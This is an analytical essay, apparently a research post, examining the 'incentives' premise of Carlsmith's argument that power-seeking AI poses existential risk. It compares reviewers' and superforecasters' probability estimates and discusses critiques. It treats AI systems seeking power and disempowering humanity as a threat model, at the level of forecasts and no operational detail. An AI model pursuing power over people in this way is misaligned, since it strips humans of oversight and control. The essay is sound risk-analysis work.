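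Thorstad's published work concentrates on a different part of the argument. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, he includes the incentives premise when he restates Carlsmith's argument, but phrases the argument in terms of "powerful and agentic" AI systems. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he argues that the case for concern needs a strong version of the instrumental convergence thesis, roughly the idea that agents with very different goals would all have reason to seek power. He concludes that none of the leading defences of that thesis establishes a strong enough version.

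His estimate of the overall risk is so small mainly because he gives 0.1% to alignment difficulty and 0.5% to disempowerment. His figures for the six premises multiply to about 0.00002%. Replacing his 20% for incentives with 80% would raise the product only to about 0.00009%.

Across the panel, the reviewers' overall estimates vary far more than their estimates for incentives. The overall estimates run from Thorstad's 0.00002% to Soares's more than 77%, a ratio of nearly four million to one, while the highest incentives estimate is only four and a half times the lowest.

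Anonymous 1, one of the reviewers in the middle at 50%, suggested that demand for machine learning might slow down. If that is the reason for the estimate, it reflects doubt about Carlsmith's starting assumption that there will be strong incentives to automate advanced capabilities. A reviewer who doubts this assumption can reasonably give a low figure without any view on whether planners are better than the alternatives.

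Anonymous 2 also gave 50% and was hesitant about the definition of APS systems. The figure may reflect uncertainty about the question more than a belief that the incentives are evenly balanced, so it is hard to treat as evidence about what developers will want.

### How much the panel's agreement is worth

The reviewers had Carlsmith's own probabilities in the report, so some of their agreement may be due to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen. On incentives, Aschenbrenner wrote, "Joe gives 80%; that seems right to me." That may be a considered judgement, but he didn't produce the estimate independently.

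The exact matches give some support to this worry. Four of the eleven reviewers repeated Carlsmith's figure for incentives, while two of the twelve repeated his 65% for feasibility and at most one matched him on each of the other four premises. Reviewers may have been more willing to accept his number on a premise that interested them less.

But anchoring can't be the full explanation. Aschenbrenner thought 65% for feasibility was too high and replaced it with 25%, so he was willing to depart from the report. People also tend to choose 80% when they think something is likely but not certain, so some reviewers might have picked it without any prompting. Telling these explanations apart would require reviewers who gave their figures before seeing Carlsmith's.

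Garfinkel's agreement is even less independent. Most of Carlsmith's reasons for doubting the premise came from Garfinkel, who says he had already met many of the report's points in earlier drafts and in conversation. The two had therefore weighed much the same considerations, partly together, before either number appeared. It is somewhat reassuring that the source of those doubts still gave the premise 80%, but his estimate counts for less as a second opinion than a stranger's would.

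Garfinkel's 0.4% is the product of his six probabilities. He later said he was surprised by how small it was, since he would have guessed a couple of percent at the time. He thought the long chain of premises might have biased the result downwards. If so, at least one of his probabilities is too low, though he didn't single out the one for incentives.

The panel was small and Open Philanthropy chose its members, so the median can't represent the opinion of AI researchers or any other profession. The reviews also can't establish a trend over time, because only Lifland's and Levinstein's appeared after 2021, and one gives a higher estimate than Carlsmith's while the other gives a lower one.

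The reviewer who withheld permission to publish was an economist, so the missing review may be a loss for this premise in particular. Whether companies will pay for planners or use cheaper specialised tools is largely a question about costs, substitutes and competition.

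## The estimates of the superforecasters

Good Judgment's superforecasters gave a final median estimate of 90% that there would be strong incentives to build APS systems, higher than Carlsmith's 80%. They put the overall risk of catastrophe at 1%, compared with his 2021 estimate of 5%, so doubt about incentives doesn't explain why their overall estimate was lower.

The FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, started the project in 2022. After FTX collapsed, Carlsmith's employer, Open Philanthropy, took over the funding and recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment. Good Judgment's forecasters would review the report and make their own predictions on its questions, as well as on when developers would build AGI and how likely it was to ruin humanity's future.

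In September 2022, 21 superforecasters each answered the questions alone. Ten described themselves as AI experts. Their survey had one question that the invited reviewers' survey lacked. After a warning about the multiple-stage fallacy, it asked whether multiplying their six figures gave a very different result from estimating the total directly, and in which direction.

Good Judgment then moved the questions to a platform where the forecasters could work as a team, challenge one another and revise their answers. Twelve more superforecasters joined at this stage. A final round of updates followed in spring 2023. The group's result is the median of everyone's last forecast.

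The date of that final round is unclear. Good Judgment's website dates its medians 6 April 2023, but *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* says that the questions reopened in May. Carlsmith contrasts the September medians with both the May results and the website's headline numbers, which suggests that these two sets of figures are the same. If so, either one date is wrong or the May round left the April medians unchanged. Both dates fall after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so the discrepancy hardly affects how to interpret the change since September.

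### The forecasts of September 2022

The table gives the first-round answers on incentives. The medians and means come from the individual forecasts that Carlsmith made public.

| Group | Incentives, given feasibility (%) | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 AI experts | 30, 60, 72, 80, 89, 90, 95, 95, 100, 100 | 89.5% | 81% |
| 11 non-experts | 20, 40, 50, 70, 70, 82, 85, 90, 95, 95, 99 | 82% | 72% |
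| All 21 | 20 to 100 | 85% | 77% |

Thirteen of the 21 superforecasters gave 80% or more, and three gave less than 50%. The middle half of the forecasts runs from 70% to 95%. The lowest, 20%, matches the lowest among the invited reviewers.

A single changed answer could have moved the superforecasters' median only as far as 82% or 89%, the forecasts on either side of it. The invited reviewers' median of 80% is less stable, since one lower answer could have pulled it down to 65%.

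The gap between experts and non-experts is much less secure. If the non-expert who said 82% had said 60% instead, the non-experts' median would have dropped to 70% and the gap would have grown from 7.5 points to 19.5. With groups this small, the difference is weak evidence about whether knowing more about AI makes people expect stronger incentives.

The first round also eases the worry that reviewers anchored on Carlsmith's figures. Four of the eleven invited reviewers who gave a figure for incentives repeated his 80%, but only one of the 21 superforecasters did. None of the superforecasters repeated his 65% for feasibility. The report they reviewed contained his predictions, so his numbers may still have influenced them in less obvious ways. But although most of this larger group gave a different figure for incentives, the group as a whole still came out only slightly above 80%.

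Forecasters who gave higher figures for incentives did not tend to give higher estimates of the overall risk. Five forecasters clearly put the overall risk at 5% or more, and their figures for incentives were 60%, 72%, 80%, 95% and 95%. Their median of 80% is below the median for the whole panel.

### From 20 percent to 100 percent

Two of the AI experts, numbers 2 and 8, put the probability of strong incentives at 100% if APS systems were feasible. Taken literally, that rules out the futures that make up Carlsmith's 20%, in which specialised tools and other non-APS systems do nearly all the valuable work. The two experts may have been rounding up, or thought that anything financially feasible must already have willing buyers.

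Expert 2 put the probability of disempowerment at zero, to the nearest tenth of a percent. Expert 8 put the probability of high-impact failures at 1 in 100,000, even assuming that APS systems were feasible, that developers had strong incentives to build them and that safe ones were much harder to build. Both experts found the incentives premise easier to accept than the later premises, where they thought the argument failed.

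The forecasters who gave the lowest figures had quite different views of the rest of the argument. AI expert 5 gave incentives only 30%, but gave high-impact failures 80% if the earlier premises held, compared with Carlsmith's 65%. Expert 5 thought serious damage was likely if developers did want APS systems and safe ones were much harder to build, so the low figure for incentives evidently didn't come just from optimism about AI in general.

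Non-expert 5 gave 40% for each of incentives, alignment difficulty and high-impact failures. These questions are very different, so the identical answers may reflect a general doubt more than a detailed judgement about incentives. However, this forecaster gave extreme answers elsewhere, including 100% for the claim that permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe.

Non-expert 8 put the probability of strong incentives at 20%. The original data also listed ".01%" for this forecaster on several other questions, but Carlsmith thought the written review warranted different entries. After discussing it with Good Judgment, he changed them to "No answer", "Less than .5%", "<.5% or 5%" and "Well below .5%". He didn't change the 20% for incentives, but the other changes show that some of the recorded numbers matched the forecasters' views only loosely.

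Double-counting doubts about feasibility can't explain these three low figures. The correction applied earlier to the invited reviewers would raise expert 5's figure only to 43% and non-expert 5's to 44%. Non-expert 8 can't have made the mistake consistently, because this forecaster gave incentives a higher probability (20%) than feasibility (15%). A forecaster might give a low figure because they expect narrow tools to do almost everything, or because they expect a healthy market for planners but wouldn't call the incentives "strong". In the second case, the forecaster could still agree with Carlsmith about what developers will build.

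Four of the ten AI experts declined to make their reviews public. They put the probability of strong incentives at 60%, 72%, 95% and 100%, so some of the high figures and some of the low ones have no published explanation. The panel's median would still be 85% without these four.

### Two definitions of strategic awareness

AI expert 10 answered every question twice, once for each of two definitions of strategic awareness. Carlsmith says the extra answers were distorting the medians, so he replaced each pair with its average. The average for incentives is 89%.

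The definition could matter a lot for this premise. The delivery planner from the discussion of Thorstad's review meets only a broad definition. A company could easily want that planner and have no use for a system that also meets a narrow definition.

For expert 10, however, the definition can't have made a dramatic difference. Neither answer could exceed 100%, so for the two to average 89%, the lower one must have been at least

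(2 × 89%) − 100% = 78%.

Both answers are therefore between 78% and 100%. Even under the less favourable definition, expert 10's estimate of the likelihood of strong incentives was close to Carlsmith's 80% or higher.

Carlsmith's decision to average the two answers made little difference to the panel's median for incentives either. If he had counted them separately, the median would have been between 83.5% and 87%, depending on how far apart they were. If he had kept only one, it would have been between 82% and 85%.

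This is only one forecaster's view. Another who thought the broad kind of awareness was enough for nearly all valuable planning would give two answers much further apart. But the other forecasters gave one number each, so their figures don't show which definition they used.

### Why the median rose to 90 percent

The superforecasters' median estimate for the incentives claim rose from 85% in September 2022 to 90% in spring 2023. In between, OpenAI released ChatGPT and then GPT-4, the group's membership changed, and its members discussed one another's forecasts. Any of these may have contributed to the rise, and the published figures don't separate their effects.

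Any of them could have produced a rise this small. If all 21 original forecasters had kept their September figures, eight newcomers above 90% and four below would have been enough to put the median of all 33 at exactly 90%. With no newcomers, the median would also have reached 90% if the forecasters at 85% and 89% had both moved up to 90%. The rise alone therefore doesn't show whether two forecasters changed their minds slightly or a new technology impressed everybody.

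The other premises give some idea of what the discussion and the new members could do.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | September 2022 median | Spring 2023 median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
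| *Overall estimate* | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The estimate for the last premise changed by far the most, falling 36.5 points. This premise asks whether the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans by AI would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith considers that substantially a question of philosophy and ethics, and improvements in chatbots are hardly evidence about it. So discussion, new members or both could probably move a median by much more than the five points by which the estimate for incentives rose.

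ChatGPT and GPT-4 may well have contributed to the rise in the feasibility figure, from 67.5% to 80%, since they showed how quickly the technology was improving. Their bearing on incentives is less clear because that question already assumes feasibility. A new system should raise the incentives estimate only if it is evidence that systems that plan are more useful than the alternatives. ChatGPT showed that people wanted capable AI, but a program that answers questions and leaves people to act is close to the kind of system that Carlsmith would count against the premise. A forecaster could therefore reasonably have raised or lowered the incentives estimate.

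The table also shows why it is risky to treat the medians as one forecaster's beliefs. The product of the six medians fell from about 0.9% in September to about 0.2% in the spring, while the panel's own median for the overall risk rose from 0.3% to 1%. The forecaster with the median estimate for one premise usually doesn't have the median estimate for the next, so multiplying the medians may not give a probability that any forecaster believed.

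### What the panel's skill is worth here

Good Judgment's forecasters earned the title "superforecaster" by doing well on short-range questions, most of which had clear answers. The incentives premise covers the period to 2070 and has no agreed threshold for "strong". If there were a modest market for AI systems that plan in 2070, people could still disagree about whether a 90% forecast was good.

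A similar doubt applies to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and subject experts about threats to humanity. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* says it is unclear how accurate the forecasts will be, partly because nobody has evaluated superforecasters over such long periods.

Some critics in the AI safety community go further and would give the superforecasters' views on AI almost no weight. They say that superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI systems would improve on standard tests, and that many know little about the arguments for expecting AI to transform the world. On this view, skill at forecasting politics is little reason to trust someone's forecasts about AI.

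A few of the panel's answers give some reason to worry that forecasters lost track of what the questions assumed. AI expert 9's six probabilities multiply to about 0.4%, but this forecaster put the overall risk at 15%. AI expert 4's multiply to less than 0.01%, but this forecaster put the overall risk at 5%. They may have preferred a direct estimate because the survey had warned them that multiplying could mislead. But both gave the same probability for the overall risk as for disempowerment, so they may have forgotten that the disempowerment question assumed all the earlier premises. A forecaster who forgot this could also have overlooked the conditions in the question about incentives.

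In spring 2023 the panel gave APS systems an 80% chance by 2070 but AGI only 40%. Carlsmith notes that the two forecasts are compatible because the thresholds differ, though he isn't sure the differences justify so large a gap. For example, a strategically aware planner that was good only at hacking could count as an APS system without being AGI.

If the panel had fairly modest systems like this in mind, its 90% estimate for incentives is easier to accept but less informative about the systems that worry Carlsmith most. An intelligence agency might pay a great deal for the automated hacker, but that wouldn't show that companies want a system that can take over their executives' work.

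Superforecasters in the XPT also gave estimates that varied widely with how the question described the AI milestone. They gave a 50% chance that "advanced AI" would exist by 2060, but in a survey after the tournament they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, under a demanding definition based on cheap AI systems.

A lack of technical knowledge could bias the incentives figure in either direction. Someone who underestimates AI may also underestimate how useful a good planner would be, which would make 90% too low. But someone who doesn't keep the APS definition in mind may answer an easier question, whether there will be strong incentives to build very capable AI of any kind. Almost everyone would say yes to that, so this mistake would make 90% too high. The second mistake seems more worrying here, because the economic value of AI in general is much easier to think about than the advantage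 of planners over other systems.

### The case for listening to the aggregate

Still, whether developers will have strong incentives to build APS systems depends not only on technical questions but also on what customers want, how competitors behave and what governments allow. Machine-learning researchers don't have a proven record on all of those questions either, and careful generalists might notice considerations that specialists miss.

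Combining many judgements also removes some of the error in each. If each of 21 forecasters had a typical error of 20 points and the errors were independent, the typical error of their average would be

20 / √21 ≈ 4.4 points.

This depends heavily on the assumption of independence, though. All 21 forecasters assessed the same report and answered nearly the same survey, so if the wording led everyone to answer ten points too high, the average would also be ten points too high. The September forecasts are more independent than the spring ones because the forecasters hadn't yet discussed their answers. The 85% is therefore more useful than the 90% as an independent check on Carlsmith's 80%, even though Carlsmith's post puts the 90% first.

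In a comment on Carlsmith's post, David Mathers said the results deserved more attention. He saw them as an outside check on the views of most big organisations in effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good. He acknowledged that some of the forecasters might belong to the movement. Even so, the panel was probably further from Carlsmith's professional circle than the reviewers Open Philanthropy chose directly.

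Carlsmith added the superforecasters to his page of reviews in October 2023, but they changed his mind only a little. He had read their arguments and found most of them unpersuasive. He was also unsure how much to defer to numbers alone, particularly on long-range questions, and he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people worry less about AI than he does.

He did accept that the results should count for something. If higher estimates from the panel would have made him more worried, then lower ones had to make him at least somewhat less worried. Some made-up numbers show why. Suppose he started with an overall risk of 10%, thought there was a 75% chance that the panel would come out below him, and would have gone up to 16% if it came out above. His estimate after a low result, x, then has to satisfy

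10% = (0.75 × x) + (0.25 × 16%),

which makes x 8%. The drop is smaller than the possible rise because he expected the low result.

Carlsmith applied this reasoning to the overall risk, which the panel estimated to be lower than he did. The panel's estimate for incentives was higher than his, so the same reasoning would raise his 80% slightly. He didn't publish a revised figure for the premise.

He also conceded that much of the skill in forecasting may lie in deciding how much weight to give each consideration, which is hard to argue about and may not show up in a written review. This is probably the best answer to complaints about the quality of the reviews, since a forecaster could write a thin paragraph about planning systems and still have a good sense of how often simpler technologies win in the market. But nobody has tested whether superforecasters can judge this well for AI over half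 a century, so the possibility is not a reason to prefer their number to a well-argued one.

Carlsmith compared himself to the experts in the XPT who still disagreed with superforecasters about extinction risks after arguing with them. A participant in the tournament replied that their subgroup had hardly argued at all, and doubted that most superforecasters there had engaged deeply with the arguments. In *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander, who had previously put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, wrote that such exercises seemed trustworthy and asked whether people should lower their estimates, but he also found it strange that experts and superforecasters were so far apart.

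These disputes are mainly about how dangerous AI is and have much less to do with the incentives premise. People who think superforecasters are too relaxed about AI usually object to the low figures for the later premises. They have little reason to call the 90% for incentives too low, and Lifland and Kokotajlo, the two invited reviewers most confident in this premise, also gave 90%.

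## Later estimates of the premise

Since 2021 many people have estimated the total risk from power-seeking AI, but very few have made a new estimate for the incentives premise. The main ones are Lifland's 90%, Levinstein's 65% and the superforecasters' final 90%. Another, from a forum argument in 2025, is about 90%. Most other later estimates either repeat Carlsmith's 80% or include incentives in a larger question without estimating them separately.

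### Carlsmith's revision of May 2022

When Carlsmith raised his estimate of the total risk to more than 10%, he also said that his probabilities for the premises had "shifted". He didn't say which ones or by how much, so nobody can work out a new figure for the incentives premise.

But that figure could have contributed only a little. The table shows what his 2021 total would have been if he had raised one premise to 100% and left the other five unchanged.

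| Premise raised to 100% | 2021 figure | New total |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 7.9% |
| Incentives | 80% | 6.4% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 12.8% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 7.9% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 12.8% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% |

Only alignment difficulty and disempowerment could have taken the total past 10% by themselves. Even certainty about both feasibility and incentives wouldn't have been enough, since the other four figures multiply to

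0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 9.9%.

So if the new total is still the product of the six premises, Carlsmith must have become more pessimistic about at least one of the last four. But the margin is thin, and he may also have been counting catastrophes that happen even though one of the premises is false, for which he would have added a percentage point or two in 2021. In that case, near-certainty about the first two premises could just about account for the change.

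Carlsmith's view of incentives could also have changed without changing his figure for the second premise. Suppose he came to expect that, in the futures where APS systems are worth building, they would be worth ten times as much as he had thought. His 80% estimate might stay the same, because he already counted those futures as having strong incentives. But the larger rewards would make a badly aligned system more tempting to deploy, which could raise his figures for the later premises.

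Carlsmith (2023), in *[Linkpost] Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, announced a version of the report less than half as long for *Essays on Longtermism*, an Oxford University Press volume that Thorstad co-edited. Carlsmith described it as an edit of the report, and people debating the premise in 2025 still quoted the 80% from 2021. There is no good basis for attributing the rise in his total estimate to incentives.

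### Two forecasts from 2022

Lifland belongs to Samotsvety, a forecasting group whose members went through Carlsmith's report section by section in weekly meetings. In 2022, eleven of them estimated the chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100. Their combined estimate was 25%, and individual estimates ranged from 3% to 91.5%.

The forecasters had to exclude futures in which some other catastrophe strikes before APS systems arrive, but they didn't have to assume that anybody builds such systems. A member who thought developers would prefer simpler systems could therefore give a lower answer. The 25% combines any doubts about incentives with doubts about whether alignment is hard and whether people could stop a takeover. The group also gave a 38% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI if developers build AGI by 2070. Doubts about feasibility and incentives don't affect this figure,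 because it assumes that AGI has been built.

If we ignore takeovers by systems that nobody had a strong incentive to build, a takeover can't be more likely than the first two premises both being true. The member with the highest takeover forecast, 91.5%, must therefore have put incentives at 91.5% or more, at least by 2100, whereas the member who said 3% could have given incentives almost any figure, including 100%.

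The "Dissolving AI Risk" model, also from 2022, did break the argument into steps. It combined survey answers, mostly from people in online communities that discuss AI risk, into many synthetic forecasts. The survey question seems to have been about incentives to build AGI. If so, the answers aren't direct estimates of Carlsmith's premise, since an APS system needn't be AGI.

The model's main estimate of the total risk was about 1.6%, but this depends heavily on how one averages the synthetic forecasts. Its author used the geometric mean of odds. This method converts each probability to odds, multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root (where n is the number of forecasts) and converts the result back to a probability. The ordinary average of the same forecasts is 9.65%, about six times as high.

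The two methods can give very different results when some forecasts are very low. If the true risk is thought equally likely to be 1% or 40%, the ordinary average is 20.5%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives only about 8%. The ordinary average is the right one for betting on the outcome. The geometric mean is easier to justify for pooling the opinions of several forecasters, which is partly why people disagreed about the model's result.

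The choice of averaging method makes little difference for the incentives premise. The ordinary average of the eleven invited reviewers' figures is about 67%, and the geometric mean of the odds gives about 70%. No reviewer gave a probability near zero, which would have made the second figure much lower. The geometric mean does not give a useful result for the superforecasters' first answers, because two superforecasters answered 100%. That corresponds to infinite odds, so even one such answer would make the group's figure 100%.

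### Whether anyone would "even try"

The harshest criticism of the 80% came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who named the multiple-stage fallacy. He was commenting on *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, an August 2025 blog post about the benefits of working on cheap safety measures that AI companies might adopt. Yudkowsky asked how "moderates" at Open Philanthropy had come to hold views that even other people could now see were absurd. One of his examples was Carlsmith's 5%, which he said involved "only an 80% chance anyone would even try to build agentic AI".

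Another commenter replied that this was "false as stated", because strong incentives to build something aren't the same as somebody trying to build it, and APS systems aren't the same as agentic AI.

The reply was correct. People try to build many things without a strong incentive. Carlsmith's report also counts AlphaGo and its successor MuZero as agentic planners, so by his definitions developers had built agentic AI before he wrote it. He can't have meant that there was a 20% chance nobody would try.

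Yudkowsky accepted the correction, but 80% could still be too low for the claim Carlsmith did make. The commenter who had corrected Yudkowsky put the premise at about 90%, and on further thought perhaps 95%. Someone else thought even 90% was far too low and offered to bet on it. They suggested that spending more than $1 billion a year towards APS systems would be a reasonable test of strong incentives, and had trouble imagining any definition that developers hadn't already met.

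The first commenter had meant something much larger than $1 billion, but also thought people would very probably pay more than $50 billion for a strong APS system if they could have one immediately. So the two hardly disagreed about how much people wanted such systems in 2025, but differed on whether that demand was enough to settle the premise.

The first commenter didn't think this was enough, because the premise concerns incentives when developers can build APS systems. By then, another kind of AI might have turned out to be surprisingly better, such as one that does the same work without understanding what power over people would bring it. Developers might then no longer have a strong reason to build APS systems, even if they had earlier spent billions hoping to build them.

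I think the first commenter was right that current spending can't settle the premise by definition. But it is still evidence, because investors who put a lot of money into one kind of system presumably expect it to beat the alternatives.

The commenter's figure also rests on a stricter reading of the premise than Carlsmith's. It excludes futures in which APS systems become attractive only long after other systems have made human intellectual work obsolete. Suppose that simpler systems automate the economy by 2045, but companies have no strong reasons to build APS systems until 2060. The premise would be true on Carlsmith's wording, since his only deadline is 2070, but false on the commenter's. Someone who assigns 90% to the stricter reading should therefore assign at least 90% to Carlsmith's.

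The date of the estimate is less clear. When asked whether the 90% was a judgement in retrospect, the commenter said it wasn't, but didn't say whether it was a current view or what a reader should have thought in 2021. The difference between 80% and 90% therefore can't show how much events since 2021 have changed anyone's mind. The 90% is also one person's rough figure, which they revised during the conversation.

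### What the criticism implies for the 80%

Even if the 80% was too low, it does little to explain Carlsmith's low total. Six equally likely premises would each need a probability of about 89% to give a total of 50%, so the incentives figure isn't far from what a much more pessimistic forecaster might use.

The commenter who defended Carlsmith's wording agreed with Yudkowsky that the report commits the multiple-stage fallacy, partly because they thought an AI takeover could easily happen without strong incentives to build APS systems. If the commenter is right, Carlsmith's allowance for that possibility is much too small, and raising the second premise to 100% wouldn't correct the mistake.

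Yudkowsky's explanation was that people who want to fit in with moderates come to believe moderate-sounding things. The superforecasters' estimate for incentives gives this some support, since it ended up above Carlsmith's 80% and most of them were probably outside his professional circle. But their estimate of the total risk was well below his. If pressure within that circle had lowered his total, outsiders should have given a higher one, unless they were under similar pressure to sound moderate. Carlsmith worried about the opposite bias.

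The participants also argued about whether the errors Yudkowsky saw had been obvious at the time. One said people should give credit for clear predictions made in advance and ignore later claims that the answer was obvious. By that standard, if 80% was too low, Kokotajlo deserves credit for the 90% in his 2021 review, and a complaint made in 2025 deserves no extra credit. Another answered that Yudkowsky was identifying a bad way of thinking, and that people can learn from such a mistake even if they would have made it themselves.

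I don't think the 80% is a good example of bad thinking. Carlsmith attributed most of his doubt to the fact that people are often wrong about what abilities a task requires. The commenter's remaining 5% or 10% doubt comes from much the same possibility, that some other kind of system will do the work better. They disagree about how likely this is, but 80% and 90% are close enough that social pressure isn't needed to explain either figure.

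In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (December 2025), Yudkowsky again accused Carlsmith of using the multiple-stage fallacy to reach about 5%, but he didn't mention the incentives figure or offer one of his own. He asked whether, before ChatGPT, anyone more pessimistic than "<10%" had controlled substantial funding at Open Philanthropy or had its reputation behind them.

Carlsmith's note putting the total above 10% appeared about six months before ChatGPT. Carlsmith had therefore publicly abandoned the 5% estimate by then, though critics were still quoting it in 2025. The note doesn't settle Yudkowsky's question about who controlled the money.

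## Whether feasibility already implies incentives

It may seem obvious that if developers can build APS systems at a price somebody can afford, somebody will have good reason to build them. If so, the incentives premise adds nothing to the feasibility premise, and anyone who assumes feasibility should put incentives at 100%, not 80% or 90%.

### The case for redundancy

Carlsmith assumes a general demand for advanced capabilities, so nobody has to show that people would pay for the work. His broad sense of "incentives" also covers APS systems that are merely the cheapest option or a by-product, so nobody has to want planning or strategic awareness either.

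The wording of the feasibility premise strengthens the case that feasibility already implies incentives. The premise requires APS systems to be both possible and "financially feasible", a phrase Carlsmith doesn't define when he gives the premise 65%. People who finance a project usually ask both whether they have the money and whether the project will pay for itself. A mining company wouldn't call a mine financially feasible if the ore were worth less than the cost of digging it up. If APS systems are financially feasible in this sense, they are worth what they cost, which already sounds like a reason to build them.

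People want the work done, APS systems can do it, and the work is worth the price, so it is hard to see why anyone would doubt that there are strong incentives to build them.

### Affordable systems that nobody needs

Competition from other systems could still remove the incentive. Suppose an APS system costs $10 billion to build and would do $30 billion worth of drug research. A company with no other way to get the research would gain $20 billion, so the system would pass even the mining company's test. But if a collection of non-APS systems could do the same research for $2 billion, the company would gain $28 billion by building those instead. Choosing the APS system would then leave it $8 billion worse off, so it would have no incentive to build that system, even though it could afford it and make a profit on it.

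Similarly, if fire-resistant wood cost less, carpenters would lose their incentive to make flammable tables, even if they could easily afford flammable wood.

This can happen to impressive technologies. Britain and France built Concorde, a supersonic passenger jet, but nearly every airline kept buying slower aircraft that carried passengers more cheaply.

Feasibility would imply incentives, and so make the second premise redundant, only if "financially feasible" meant that APS systems are worth building compared with everything else that could do the job. Carlsmith can't mean this, because the 20% probability he gives to the second premise being false consists mainly of futures in which APS systems are feasible but non-APS systems do nearly all the work. That definition would make those futures impossible.

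The by-product argument makes a better case that the incentives premise is redundant, because it doesn't depend on what "feasible" means. If every system good enough to automate advanced capabilities became a strategically aware planner, there would be no alternative to APS systems, and the general demand that Carlsmith assumes would be demand for them. But this is a claim about how AI works, and Garfinkel doubted it.

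### Strong evidence is not implication

Feasibility could still be strong evidence of incentives. Technologies rarely become affordable unless people work on them, and people mostly work on things they expect to be useful.

Suppose a forecaster, Anna, thinks there is an even chance that APS systems will be better than the alternatives for a good deal of valuable work. If they are, developers will put a lot of effort into them, and she gives them a 90% chance of becoming feasible by 2070. If they aren't, fewer people will bother, and she gives them 30%. Her probability of feasibility is then

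(0.5 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.3) = 60%,

and her probability that APS systems are worth building, given that they are feasible, is

(0.5 × 0.9) / 0.6 = 75%.

Anna's estimate rises from 50% to 75% if APS systems are assumed to be feasible. If feasibility logically implied incentives, it would rise to 100%. The remaining 25% covers futures in which somebody works out how to build APS systems but something else does the job better.

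The size of the change depends on why APS systems become feasible. If they were a by-product of general progress in computing, they might be just as likely to become feasible whether or not anyone had much use for them. Feasibility would then be no evidence about incentives, and Anna's estimate would stay at 50%.

### Two readers with the same view

Tom and Anna both think there is a 45% chance that APS systems will be both feasible and worth building. They differ only in what they mean by "financially feasible." For Tom, a system counts as financially feasible only if it is worth building compared with the alternatives. So Anna answers 60% for feasibility and 75% for incentives, while Tom answers 45% and 100%.

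Someone who looked only at the second premise would conclude that Anna has serious doubts about the demand for APS systems and that Tom has none. Their joint probabilities show that they agree:

0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45 × 1.00 = 45%.

The difference doesn't harm the rest of the argument as long as each of them sticks to one reading. If Anna multiplied Tom's 45% for feasibility by her own 75% for incentives, she would get about 34%, because she would be counting competition from other systems twice. If Tom multiplied Anna's 60% by his own 100%, he would get 60%, because he would be leaving that competition out.

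### What the superforecasters' answers suggest

We can roughly test how much this matters in practice by looking at the 21 superforecasters who answered alone in September 2022. If they had differed only in the way Anna and Tom do, those who gave low figures for feasibility would have given high figures for incentives, and everyone's joint probability would have been the same. The table shows some of their answers.

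| Forecaster | Feasibility | Incentives, given feasibility | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI expert 8 | 35% | 100% | 35% |
| Non-expert 5 | 90% | 40% | 36% |
| Non-expert 7 | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| AI expert 5 | 70% | 30% | 21% |
| AI expert 2 | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Non-expert 8 | 15% | 20% | 3% |
| Non-expert 9 | 90% | 99% | 89% |

Some of these forecasters look like Anna and Tom. AI expert 8 and non-expert 5 are 60 points apart on incentives but only one point apart on the joint probability. AI expert 5 and non-expert 7 are also 60 points apart on incentives, and only three apart on the joint probability. AI expert 2, who gave 10% for feasibility and 100% for incentives, may have read feasibility as Tom does but been much more doubtful that APS systems would meet the standard.

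Different interpretations can't explain the disagreement between non-experts 8 and 9, though, because one thinks it very unlikely that APS systems will be both feasible and worth building, and the other thinks it very likely.

Across all 21 forecasters, the joint probabilities range from 2.5% to 89%, with a median of 42% and the middle half between 21% and 72%. The correlation between the two answers is about 0.06, where 0 means no straight-line relationship. If everyone had held the same view but read the premise differently, the correlation would have been close to −1. Different readings therefore can't explain most of the spread.

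Forecasters who have high expectations of AI will tend to give high figures for both feasibility and incentives, which raises the correlation between the two and could hide an effect that lowers it. The sample is also small, so the usual 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.4 to 0.5.

The seven superforecasters who put incentives at 95% or more are the most likely to have read feasibility as Tom does, so we would expect them to give it lower probabilities than the other fourteen did. Their median for feasibility is lower, at 60% compared with about 69%, but their answers range from 9% to 90%, so the difference is very weak evidence.

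Among the eleven invited reviewers who gave both figures, the correlation between the two is about −0.5, which is more like what different readings would produce. But their joint probabilities still range from 8% to 69%, and with only eleven people, a correlation of that size could easily be chance. The reviewers may also have pictured APS systems of different sophistication, which would produce the same pattern.

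### Soares's estimate without the premise

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), Nate Soares used the three-premise version of the argument from Carlsmith's appendix, which leaves out incentives. Soares led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, at the time. He gave 85% to feasibility, 95% to alignment difficulty given feasibility alone, and 95% to catastrophe given both. The product is 77%, compared with Carlsmith's 5%.

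In the same comments, Soares also gave "off the cuff" probabilities for all six premises, rounded to the nearest 5%. He gave incentives 100%, which means at least 97.5% before rounding. Including him with the other eleven reviewers would leave the median at 80%.

Soares's view of planning suggests a reason for the 100%, though he didn't argue for it directly. He suspected that he saw agentic planning as a much weaker condition than Carlsmith did. Suppose engineers want to design a tiny factory out of proteins, and they train a model to predict where every atom in an enzyme will be. Most of the atoms are in the middle of the enzyme, so most of the model's effort goes there, but the engineers only care about the few atoms that determine whether the enzyme reacts with a certain catalyst. A system that could design a working factory would have to concentrate on the questions that matter for the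 result, and Soares would call that planning in pursuit of an objective. If he is right, a company that wants the factory has no non-planning alternative.

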